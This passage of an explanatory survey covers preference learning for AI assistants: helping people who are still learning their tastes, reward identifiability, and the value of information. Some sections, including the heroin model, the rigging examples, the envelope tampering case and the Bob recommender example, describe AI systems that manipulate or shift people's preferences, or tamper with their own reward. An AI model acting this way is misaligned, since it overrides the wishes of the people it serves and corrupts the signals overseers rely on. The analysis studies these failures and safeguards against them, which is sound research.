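Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the person always asks for what has seemed best so far, but that person could also get stuck without an assistant. The assistant does more harm to someone who experiments. Without the assistant, a person who picks a wine at random one evening in ten will keep trying the new one and learn that it is better. With the assistant, their many requests for the usual wine usually outweigh their few requests for the new one, so they don't get the new wine when they ask for it.

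A different assistant can help both people. It serves the new wine on a schedule, for example on the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th evenings and so on, whatever the person asks for. On other evenings it follows the most common request. The experiments never stop, so the person's estimate approaches the truth, but the experiments become so rare that the average loss from them approaches zero. Chan and colleagues show that a schedule of this kind works for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far.

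### A bad strategy that is easy to help

Another simple way to choose is to stay with an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. Without help, a person who does this never settles on one option. In the wine example, they switch away from the new wine after 20% of the evenings they drink it and from the usual wine after 50%, so in the long run they drink the new wine about 71% of the time. They enjoy about 71% of their evenings when they could enjoy 80%, and more experience doesn't improve their results.

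With an assistant, the same strategy does as well as any other. The assistant can tell whether the person enjoyed last night's wine by whether they ask for it again tonight. As long as results are simply good or bad, the assistant therefore knows every result exactly and can use the best known method for slot machines on the person's behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and assistant together then match the lowest regret any learner could achieve.

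For this to work, the assistant has to treat each request as a report on last night's wine rather than as a wish. Even after the assistant has settled on the new wine, the person will ask for the usual one after every disappointing bottle, which happens on a fifth of evenings. This would work even if the requests weren't sensible and the person asked for one fixed option after a good result and another after a bad one.

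The requests have to carry enough information, whatever form they take. If the assistant is to pick the wrong one of N options with probability at most f, the person's requests must contain at least

(1 − f)·log₂N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. A person who chooses well but erratically may therefore be harder to help than one who chooses badly in a predictable way.

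### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these results with four options, 50 rounds and five kinds of simulated person. Each choice gave a reward of 1 or 0. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of person, and another to assist someone who already knew what they liked and occasionally made mistakes. The table shows how much each network changed the total reward, compared with no assistance.

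| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant trained for that person | Assistant trained for someone who knows what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional experiments | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a good result, switch after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Extra credit for little-tried options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
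| A near-optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right assistant, the person who stays or switches had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. The loss in the last row comes from imperfect training, since an assistant that granted every request would have done no harm. But the losses in the right-hand column come from assuming that a learner already knows what they want. Assistants trained on the wrong model of how the person learns also did worse, although the one trained for the occasional experimenter helped all four of the weaker learners.

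The researchers also checked what an observer would infer from just five choices. For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed the person knew what they liked had a worse estimate of the options' values after those choices than before seeing any.

In another version, the assistant could act itself or let the person act, and it saw the person's choices only when it let them act. The assistant trained for a person still learning what they liked first tried out options so the person could learn about them, then watched the person choose, and finally stuck with the best option. The assistant trained for a person who already knew what they liked skipped the first stage.

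Chan later criticised the work in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He considers the lock-in result the main contribution and worries that the setting is "so simplified as to be uninteresting". The paper called it surprising that a worse learner can be easier to help, which he now thinks was fairly obvious. He would have preferred a test on real people, even in a toy problem, to most of the other theorems and experiments. The training method also did not address the hardest practical question, which is how to build a model of human learning into an assistant when nobody knows which strategy a given person follows.

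### Watching a learner

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can infer, without intervening, about a person who is still learning. They first assume only that the person learns well enough for their average regret to shrink to zero. The observer can then find the person's favourite option by guessing whatever the person chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from this rule is at most 1 more than the person's regret.

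But the observer can't count on learning anything else. A person who takes the same option every time has zero regret whether they like it far more than the others or are indifferent between all of them. No method can guarantee an average error that shrinks to zero in this case.

The observer can learn more from a noisy-rational person whose estimates approach the truth. If the observer knows β, the rates at which this person takes worse options reveal the differences in value. When the person learns at a typical speed, halving the observer's average error takes roughly four times as many choices. An assistant that overrides requests must record what the person asked for, because the assistant's own picks don't show how often the person would take worse options.

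People may also learn in a biased way. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a biased user in one environment can act exactly like an unbiased user in another, so an observer who only watches may never tell them apart. For confirmation bias (discounting evidence against what one already believes), the assistant can tell them apart by deliberately making the person's choices fail for a limited number of rounds, because the two kinds of user will react differently.

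### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

In all of these models, the person's utility function stays the same while their knowledge of it improves. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from a change of taste. Someone who asks for better wine after a month of drinking it may have discovered that they always would have liked it, or they may have come to like it by drinking it.

An experiment on emotional support shows how hard it is to tell whether help has changed what a person knows or what they want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner, largely at random, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose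 an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

The participant counts suggest that most of the change in people's choices came from the conversations with a human. Before the conversations, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen the AI. So the AI's share hardly changed among people who talked to it, but fell by about 17 points among people who talked to a human.

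Some of this looks like learning. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Among those who had originally wanted a human, opinion of the AI's support rose to about where it had started among those who chose the AI. But a conversation that changes someone's opinion of AI support may also change what they want from support, and their next choice would look the same whether or not it did.

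Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Among people told to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while among those who discussed impersonal topics it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. The study measured survey answers and did not check whom participants turned to in their lives. The researchers also excluded or lost more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked the daily chats may have been more likely to leave.

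The wording of a question can shift what people say they prefer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers reworded the questions so that people would compare two behaviours the way the learning algorithm assumed they did. The algorithm learned a more accurate reward function when the researchers asked, in effect, how much each behaviour improved the prospects of future reward, but asking about regret did not consistently improve the results.

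### The heroin model

An assistant that can change what someone wants might do so because the new want is easier to satisfy. Stuart Armstrong argued in his post *Heroin model* that this can happen even if the assistant believes the person's preferences are fixed.

In the model, the assistant either forces heroin on a person or doesn't. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. A person forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, while one who wasn't will mildly avoid it.

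The assistant considers simple utility functions, in which the person likes or dislikes heroin to some degree whatever happens. It also considers compound ones, such as "strongly wants heroin if forced to take it, and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise". It begins with a 45% probability that the person dislikes heroin and a 45% probability that they strongly dislike it. Forcing heroin on them is worth −1 in the first case and −2 in the second. Even if the remaining 10% all goes to someone who loves heroin and would score +2, the expected value of forcing it is

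0.45·(−1) + 0.45·(−2) + 0.1·2 = −1.15.

By the same sum, leaving the person alone is worth at least +1.15, so the assistant leaves them alone.

Learning to predict a person better can make the assistant serve them worse. Suppose the assistant learns exactly how people react to heroin before it acts. It assumes that people choose rationally, and the compound utility function just described is the only one on its list that makes both reactions rational. Under that function, the person gets what they want either way, but wants it more strongly with heroin. Forcing heroin on them scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the assistant forces it on them.

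The error is the assumption about how choices relate to preferences. Being forced to take heroin changes what the person wants, so they will seek more of it whatever their original utility function was. An assistant that knew this would learn nothing about that function from the person's craving. It would still believe that heroin is bad for them, so it would leave them alone.

A commenter on *Heroin model* objected that the assistant's decision has no basis even under the assistant's own assumptions. The person never chooses whether to be forced, so their behaviour can't show how good the heroin branch is compared with the other branch. If every score in the heroin branch were 1,000 lower, the model would predict the same behaviour, but the assistant's decision would be reversed.

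Armstrong replied that he had meant the assistant to treat a desperate search for heroin as evidence of a high reward. The commenter asked why it wasn't evidence of misery without heroin, and Armstrong conceded the point. The commenter suggested checking whether the person tries to bring about or prevent the event that separates the branches. If they do neither, the assistant should treat the branches as equally good, so it has no reason to push the person into either. This repairs the model when the person can see the event coming and do something about it, but it helps less if the assistant acts without warning.

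### A test for biased learning

Armstrong proposed a general test for learning processes that an assistant could steer. According to *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a process is unbiased if the expected probability of each candidate reward function R,

Σ P(h | π)·P(R | h),

is the same for every policy π that the assistant might follow. The sum runs over every history h that could unfold, and P(R | h) is what the assistant would believe at the end of it. Ordinary learning from evidence has this property. Before opening a letter, you may expect it to change your mind, but you can't expect it to change your mind in a particular direction, or you would have changed it already.

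*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a slightly weaker version of the condition, called unriggability. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 to a would-be banker, and success as a doctor is worth 1 to a would-be doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. A child who wants the highest score asks the mother, even if asking her loses 1 point under either career, because 9 is still more than 1. The child learns nothing by asking, having already known what she would say. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a sacrifice that is certain to leave it worse off by every reward function it is considering, as this one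 is.

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win instead. The probability that it will want White to win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

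Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and the agent's observations only reveal those facts. The career example meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, but the choice of which parent to ask can still change the answer.

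Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by changing its target. If they tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had they never turned the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering. Like the unaided choice, this target has the drawback that nobody observes it.

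The researchers tried both designs in a small simulated world with a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent knew it. The ordinary agent avoided asking them and went for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own uncertain standard and −0.1 by the parents' standard. An agent that aimed at what the mother would have said if asked went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

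### What the right causal model can fix

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought that a sensibly designed assistant would not have this problem. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2016 post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, he argued that a designer would naturally build a model in which the person's values are fixed before the assistant first acts. The person's words and actions would depend on those values, and perhaps also on the assistant. Learning in such a model is automatically unbiased.

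Suppose the assistant could make someone say that they like death. If it knows that it caused the words, it learns nothing from them about the person's values. If it doesn't know, it has no reason to cause them. Christiano could see no intermediate case in which the assistant would manipulate anyone.

The heroin model is such a case. The assistant can predict exactly how its action will change the person's behaviour, but it takes the changed behaviour as a sincere expression of what they always wanted under those conditions. By its own assessment, it even passes Armstrong's test, because it attributes the same compound utility function to the person whether or not it forces heroin on them. In the same discussion, Armstrong gave the example of someone who says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. An assistant that assumes people are always rational and truthful will conclude that they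 enjoy having a gun pointed at them.

So Christiano is right that a correct model removes the incentive, but the designer has to know which effects of the assistant reveal a preference and which ones replace it. More data on behaviour won't settle this. Armstrong pointed out that the heroin story has the same structure as one in which the assistant gives someone a single sock and they go looking for another. Few people would say that the first sock had corrupted their values. (The next section takes up the general problem of separating preferences from irrationality.)

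### Which wants count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person has one fixed set of preferences. In their model, the person's reward function can change at each step, partly because of what the AI system does. The designer has to decide which of the person's successive reward functions to use to evaluate each step.

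Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see them all the time. The first one is worth −100 to Bob as he is now, and each later one is worth +100 to the person he becomes. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have an objective much like this.

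They compare eight possible objectives and find serious problems with all of them. The table gives five.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, because he is easier to please afterwards |
| The person's at the end | The system can ignore every objection Bob had beforehand |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
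| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system gets no credit for improving someone's judgment, as a good teacher would |
| Every possible version of the person must agree | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

Even a system that serves a person's original wishes can influence them in ways they would regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable.

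As Armstrong did with his sock example, Carroll and colleagues kept the mathematics of Bob's case and changed the story so that the influence seemed welcome. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not determine which reward function should count, and that someone has to make a moral judgment. They are still fairly optimistic about practice, because people manage to help friends and children whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

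*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much an AI system may shift a person's preferences, both in total over some period and at each step. If the system represents those preferences as probabilities of choosing each option, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions can measure both shifts. The proposal lets the baseline vary with the setting. For most systems it might be the person's preferences with minimal intervention, while for a teaching system it might be the effect of a human tutor.

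Limits like these would slow down a system that was converting Bob, and give him or someone else time to notice. But a small change can still be bad, and the distance doesn't measure the direction of the change. To measure the shift, the system also has to estimate what the person would have chosen without its help, using choices that its help has already affected.

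## Which utility functions remain consistent with the choices

Even when a person chooses alone and never makes a mistake, their choices don't fully determine their utility function. An observer who sees them choose between two bottles of wine at every price can infer how much more they value one bottle than the other, but not how much they value either one. When the person acts over several steps, even more of the utility function is undetermined, because the observer can't tell which step a reward belongs to.

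### Functions that produce the same behaviour

A person at home can stay in, which is worth 0 to them, or walk to the wine shop, where they can buy a bottle or leave without one. Here are two reward functions they might have.

| Step | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the shop | −1 | 2 |
| Buy a bottle | 5 | 2 |
| Leave without one | 0 | −3 |

Under the first function, the person dislikes the walk and enjoys the wine. Under the second, the person enjoys the walk, likes the wine less and hates to leave with nothing. But the utilities of walking and buying add up to 4 under both functions, and those of walking and leaving add up to −1. A rational person therefore behaves the same way under either function. So does a noisy-rational person who looks ahead, because the gap between buying and leaving is 5 under both. An observer therefore can't tell which function is right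 from unaided shopping trips, however many are recorded.

To get the second function from the first, add 3 to the step that enters the shop and subtract 3 from each step that leaves it. Engineers call this potential shaping. In general, they pick a number Φ for each situation and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a takes the person from situation s to situation s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards (1 in the example).

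*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) groups together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. If the observer sees only perfect behaviour, a group contains every function with the same best actions, so the bottle could be worth 5 or 500. Noisy-rational behaviour gives smaller groups, whose members differ only by potential shaping and by how they divide a reward among chance outcomes.

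Comparisons between parts of a trip, such as the walk alone against the purchase alone, can reveal even more. With unlimited noisy comparisons and a known β, the observer could work out the reward of every step that can happen. Perfectly accurate comparisons would reveal less, as Skalse and colleagues point out, because they contain no mistakes from which the observer could judge how strong each preference is.

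### When help changes the situation

Both functions give the same predictions for further shopping trips, but they differ on whether the person would benefit from having an assistant deliver the wine. If a bottle is worth the same however it arrives, delivery is worth 5 under the first function, more than the 4 from walking. Under the second, delivery is worth only 2, and the person would lose a walk they enjoy.

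Chance outcomes cause a worse problem. Suppose half the shop's bottles are corked and the person can't tell which. Their choices depend only on the average value of a purchase. If that average is 5, the choices fit a person who values a good bottle at 10 and a corked one at 0, but also one who values a good bottle at 4 and a corked one at 6. An assistant that spotted the corked bottles and steered the person away from them would raise the value of a purchase to 10 in the first case and lower it to 4 in the second.

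Skalse and colleagues prove that when the help changes the probabilities of what follows an action, a utility function can fit all the earlier behaviour and still give that action any value in the new situation. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. An observer would reject a function that prefers corked wine, but because of what they already believe about people, since the recorded choices are consistent with it.

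### Estimating the whole set

When several utility functions fit a person's choices, many methods return only one. Some researchers now estimate the whole set of consistent functions, which they call the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward function and keep the functions that satisfy every constraint.

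The constraints don't have to assume that the person chose perfectly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several demonstrators who share a reward function and pursue it imperfectly. They assume only that each one falls short of the best possible result by at most a known amount ε. A function r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

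(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator's total under r) ≤ ε.

In an earlier example, a person's choices between two bottles of wine implied that one bottle was worth $45 to $60 more to them than the other. If each choice might have left them up to $5 worse off than the alternative, the range widens to $40 to $65. The observer doesn't need a formula for the mistakes, which can be random or all go in the same direction.

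The observer can sometimes learn the best behaviour even when nobody has demonstrated it. Kim and colleagues simulated a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew the right move at one portal and ignored the others. Any function that makes that move a serious mistake is eliminated, and different demonstrators eliminate different functions. They then measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred function, with zero meaning no shortfall. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A standard method based on noisy-rational choice barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often.

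They also trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool. With their method, the model ranked the correct solution above a near miss 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method and 50% for random guessing.

The method depends on knowing ε. A value that is too small can exclude the true utility function from the set, while one that is too large rules out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous value and tightening it while checking performance. Checking performance is easier for arithmetic, where anyone can verify the answer, than for a taste in wine. The set also always contains the function that values everything equally, under which no behaviour is a mistake. To avoid choosing that function, Kim and colleagues pick the one under which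 the demonstrators outperform some behaviour known to be poor by the largest margin.

### What people want and how well they pursue it

An observer who assumes no limit on how badly the person chooses can infer almost nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation but sees neither the reward function nor the planner. Any reward function fits this behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

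In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet the call is rational under either.

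An assistant that knows only the behaviour therefore can't rule out doing great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and others showing that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. If two bottles can each have any value from −1 to 1, serving the wrong one can mean a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, which is the best the assistant can do in the worst case.

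A scientist faced with many theories that fit the data would usually prefer the simplest. But three of the simplest explanations of any person's behaviour are absurd:

- They want nothing, and act as they do by reflex.
- They want to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeed perfectly.
- They want the opposite of whatever they do, and fail perfectly.

Each of these absurd explanations consists of a description of the behaviour plus a line or two. No explanation can be much shorter, because the behaviour can be calculated from any working explanation. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how far irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay. In an experiment by Ariely and others, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Under the usual mathematical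 version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so a realistic explanation 20 bits longer than an absurd one starts out about a million times less probable.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic utility function from its negative, because reversing both the utility function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description.

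Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the absurd explanations and the reversed function, assuming a reasonable language for measuring length. (In a contrived language, the true explanation could be the shortest.) They only conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer. In support, they note that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which choices are rational. We would expect less disagreement if behaviour settled the matter.

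### What modest assumptions restore

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. The researchers see "no reason for despair", because a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, might be sufficient to infer a person's utility function.

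For the two bottles of wine, three assumptions are enough to infer the difference in their value to the person, without specifying what the person's mistakes look like. The assumptions are that the person would rather have more money than less, that the value of a bottle to them doesn't depend on its price, and that they take the better deal more than half the time. As the price gap widens, the person goes from mostly buying the expensive bottle to mostly buying the cheap one, and the gap at which they buy each equally often is the difference in value. The reversed utility function is ruled out because under it the person would usually be taking the worse deal. The limit ε used by Kim and colleagues rules it out in a similar way, since someone who wanted the opposite of what they did would fall far short of their best possible result.

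The assumptions can still be false. A price can act like the digits in Ariely's experiment and make the bottle seem more valuable, and then the gap at which the person switches is misleading. Researchers have therefore built models of particular biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention models of people who discount the future unevenly or dislike risk. According to them, Chan and others (2021) found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Milli and Dragan's small example showed that a better model doesn't always reduce the errors.

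Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and others tried this in 2019 but ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect every model of behaviour to remain partly wrong, because building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

When a person's choices don't reveal their utility function, evidence about how they made those choices can help. Alice was after the money if she worked out her chances from the cards, and after Bob if she worked them out from his manner. Using such evidence requires knowing what the steps of her reasoning mean, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

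### What the person expected the assistant to do

When the observer helps, the person's expectations about that help are also unknown. In the apples and wine example, not knowing the expected subsidy could only enlarge the set of utility functions consistent with the choices.

How much information the observer loses about the person's utility function depends on whether the person expects the same share of help in every choice. Suppose someone buys the better of two wines at a price gap of $45 but not at $60, and the better of two cheeses at a gap of $9 but not at $12. They expect the assistant to pay a fixed share ŝ of the bill, which is less than all of it, but the observer doesn't know ŝ. The difference between the wines is worth between 45(1 − ŝ) and 60(1 − ŝ) dollars to them, and the difference between the cheeses is worth between 9(1 − ŝ) and 12(1 − ŝ) dollars. Dividing the first by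 the second cancels the unknown share, so the observer can infer that the difference between the wines is worth between 3.75 and 6.7 times as much to this person as the difference between the cheeses.

The ratio is enough to choose which of the two to upgrade if both upgrades cost the same, but not to decide whether either is worth its price. If the person expected help with the wine but not with the cheese, the observer can't infer even the ratio from the choices.

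### Which options the person thought they had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only one pack of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging, and buys it. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

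The researchers simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava to see which errors of this kind do the most damage. Each person picked the best route from their own list of options, while the robot assumed a different list. Each row of the table shows how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct list, averaged over 24 cases. "The best option" means the best on either list.

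| The robot's list | Was the best option on the person's list? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel exactly because, if the person would pick the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. The median loss was zero in every row, so the robot's error often made no difference to how well it did. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person picks the better of two bad routes, and every other route on the robot's list is better than the one they picked. The robot then infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

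Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person chose from a long list of options, which makes such disasters less likely. But a long list can also lead the robot to the more ordinary mistake of inferring that the person rejected something they never saw, as in the peanut example, which belongs in the fourth row, where the robot's list was already too long.

An assistant is especially likely to assume wrongly that a person knows what help it can offer. Suppose someone buys a single bottle because that is all they can carry. The assistant would have carried a case, assumes they knew this, and concludes that they want only one. The assistant can also make the opposite error. If a person orders a wardrobe in pieces because they expect the assistant to put it together, an assistant that hadn't thought of this may conclude that they enjoy assembling furniture. In both cases the observer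 can keep every utility function that fits the choice under either list of options, but this leaves a larger set of candidates.

Help can also override what a person wants, as in the heroin model. In a milder example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and takes the purchase that follows as proof that they like the product. They propose that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores far below the best possible by their own reward function. The observer must already know that reward function to apply the test. The test also has no neutral baseline, so failing to correct a person's ordinary mistakes would count as overriding their preferences.

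### Choices that an assistant makes or recommends

Sometimes the record contains choices that the person didn't make. Suleymanov models an AI agent that follows the person's preferences with probability α and its own preferences otherwise, so that it picks x with probability

α·u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α)·v(x)/Σv(y).

The positive weights u and v serve as the exponentials in the noisy-rational formula. The same model could describe a shared wine account with no record of who picked each bottle.

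In one of his examples, the person's weights for three options x, y and z are 3, 2 and 1, the agent's own are 1, 2 and 3, and α is one half. Offered all three, the agent picks each a third of the time. With z removed, it picks y eight times for every seven times it picks x. For a single noisy-rational chooser, removing z would not change the odds between x and y, so the shift shows that the choices reflect two different sets of preferences.

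If the observer also has a record of the person's own choices, the size of the shift reveals α. Let S be the menu of all three options and T the menu of x and y, and let ρ(x, S) be how often the agent picks x from S. The quantity

ρ(x, S)·ρ(y, T) − ρ(y, S)·ρ(x, T)

is zero for a single noisy-rational chooser and 1/45 here. Next, the observer does the same calculation with the agent's choices from S and the person's from T, then the other way round, and adds the two results, which gives 2/45. Dividing 1/45 by 2/45 gives α = 1/2. Subtracting the person's part from the agent's record then leaves the agent's own preferences.

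An observer who sees only the agent's choices, among at least four options, can still recover both sets of weights in almost every case, but can't tell which set belongs to the person. In another example, the data fit an agent that follows the person three quarters of the time. They fit equally well if the agent follows the person a quarter of the time and the two sets of weights are swapped. An observer who knows that the agent follows the person more than half the time can tell which set is the person's.

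The method works only if α is the same for every menu. On a shared account, a person might leave dull purchases to the assistant and make the important ones themselves, which would make the calculation invalid. The person's own record must also contain only unaided choices, or the observer will subtract the wrong preferences.

A person may instead buy whatever an assistant recommends. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an assistant that has a fixed ranking but may misunderstand the request. They assume only that if the assistant considers an option for one request, it also considers that option for any broader request. Suppose it recommends bottle B when asked for a French red, and bottle A when asked for any red. It must have considered B both times, so it ranks A above B, however badly it misunderstood either request. Kops and Tsakas prove that some ranking explains all the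 recommendations exactly when comparisons of this kind never form a loop.

Several rankings are usually consistent with the choices. In an example with three options, the recommendations show that the assistant ranks x above y, but they don't show where z ranks. To identify the whole ranking, the observer has to assume that the assistant only misunderstands by swapping names, as if it consistently took Rioja for Chianti and Chianti for Rioja. Asking for each item on its own then reveals the swaps. If the assistant always recommends an available option but may overlook options in any pattern, its recommendations reveal nothing about its ranking.

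The observer recovers the assistant's ranking of the options, which may differ from the person's even if every recommendation the assistant made suited them.

### When the remaining uncertainty matters

An assistant doesn't need to know which utility function is right if the same help is best under all those that remain. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to test whether a kind of data is good enough for a purpose. The data passes if any two functions it can't distinguish lead to the same result. Most kinds of data they study pass when the purpose is to find the best behaviour in the situation where the person was observed. Accurate comparisons can fail when outcomes are uncertain, because they only rank the outcomes, and choosing between gambles also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

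In the earlier example, the person's choices showed that the expensive bottle is worth $45 to $60 more to them than the cheap one. If the price gap is $40, the expensive bottle is the better purchase under every remaining utility function, so the $15 of uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. At a gap of $50, the uncertainty matters because an assistant that chooses an arbitrary function from the set might choose one with a difference of $46 and buy the cheap bottle. That would leave the person $10 worse off if the true difference is $60.

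Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the help whose worst result over the whole set is least bad:

choose x to minimise max L(r, x), with the maximum taken over every r in the set,

where L(r, x) is the loss from help x if r is the true function. At a gap of $50, the expensive bottle loses at most $5 and the cheap one at most $10, so the assistant buys the expensive one. The remaining $5 measures how uninformative the data are for this decision. For the decision at a gap of $40, the same data score zero. Choices that the person made for free are no help in deciding whether to pay $50 more for the expensive bottle, but they are quite enough for a host who is giving one of the two away.

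The safest help, meaning the help with the best worst case, may not be the best help under any utility function in the set. If the person in the paperclip game cares about only one of the two goods, and the robot doesn't know which, making 50 of each guarantees the person 50 of the good they value. Making 90 of one kind gives them either 90 or none. The worst-case rule therefore picks 50 of each, which would be ideal only for someone who valued the two goods about equally, a possibility the robot has already ruled out.

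The rule also ignores how likely each function is. If the expensive bottle costs $50 more, and is worth $46 more with 95% probability and $60 more otherwise, following the rule still means buying it. The average loss is then $3.80, compared with 50 cents for the cheap bottle. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the observer has no such probabilities, but an assistant that has them and trusts them can do better.

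The guarantee holds only if the true function is in the set. The range of $45 to $60 assumed that the person was paying. If they might have expected the assistant to pay any share of the bill, the difference in value could be anything from zero to $60. At a price gap of $50, buying the expensive bottle could lose up to $50, while buying the cheap one could still lose only $10, so the same rule applied to the same two choices now selects the cheap bottle.

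## How the assistant can narrow the set

When the best help depends on which of the remaining utility functions is correct, the assistant can look for more evidence. The person usually loses time, money or help they would otherwise have had while it does this, so the assistant first has to work out what the evidence is worth.

### What information is worth

Information is worth something to a decision only if it might change the decision. In an earlier example, an item costs $10 and its value to the person, v, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $16. With no further information, the assistant shouldn't buy the item, because its average value is only $8. If the assistant knew v, it would buy whenever v was above 10. That happens 3/8 of the time, and each such purchase gains $3 on average, so knowing v exactly is worth 3/8 × 3 = $1.125. In general, the value of information is

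(average, over the possible answers, of the best result given that answer) − (best result with no answer).

If the person says only whether v is above 10, the assistant makes the same purchases as it would if it knew v exactly, so this yes-or-no answer is also worth $1.125. Asking whether v is above some other amount t is worth (16 − t)(t − 4)/32, which is $1 when t is 8 or 12. If t is below 4, the answer is worth nothing, because even a "yes" wouldn't justify the purchase. Asking about $10 is more useful than asking about $8, even though asking about $8 splits the possibilities in half and so shrinks the consistent set the most on average.

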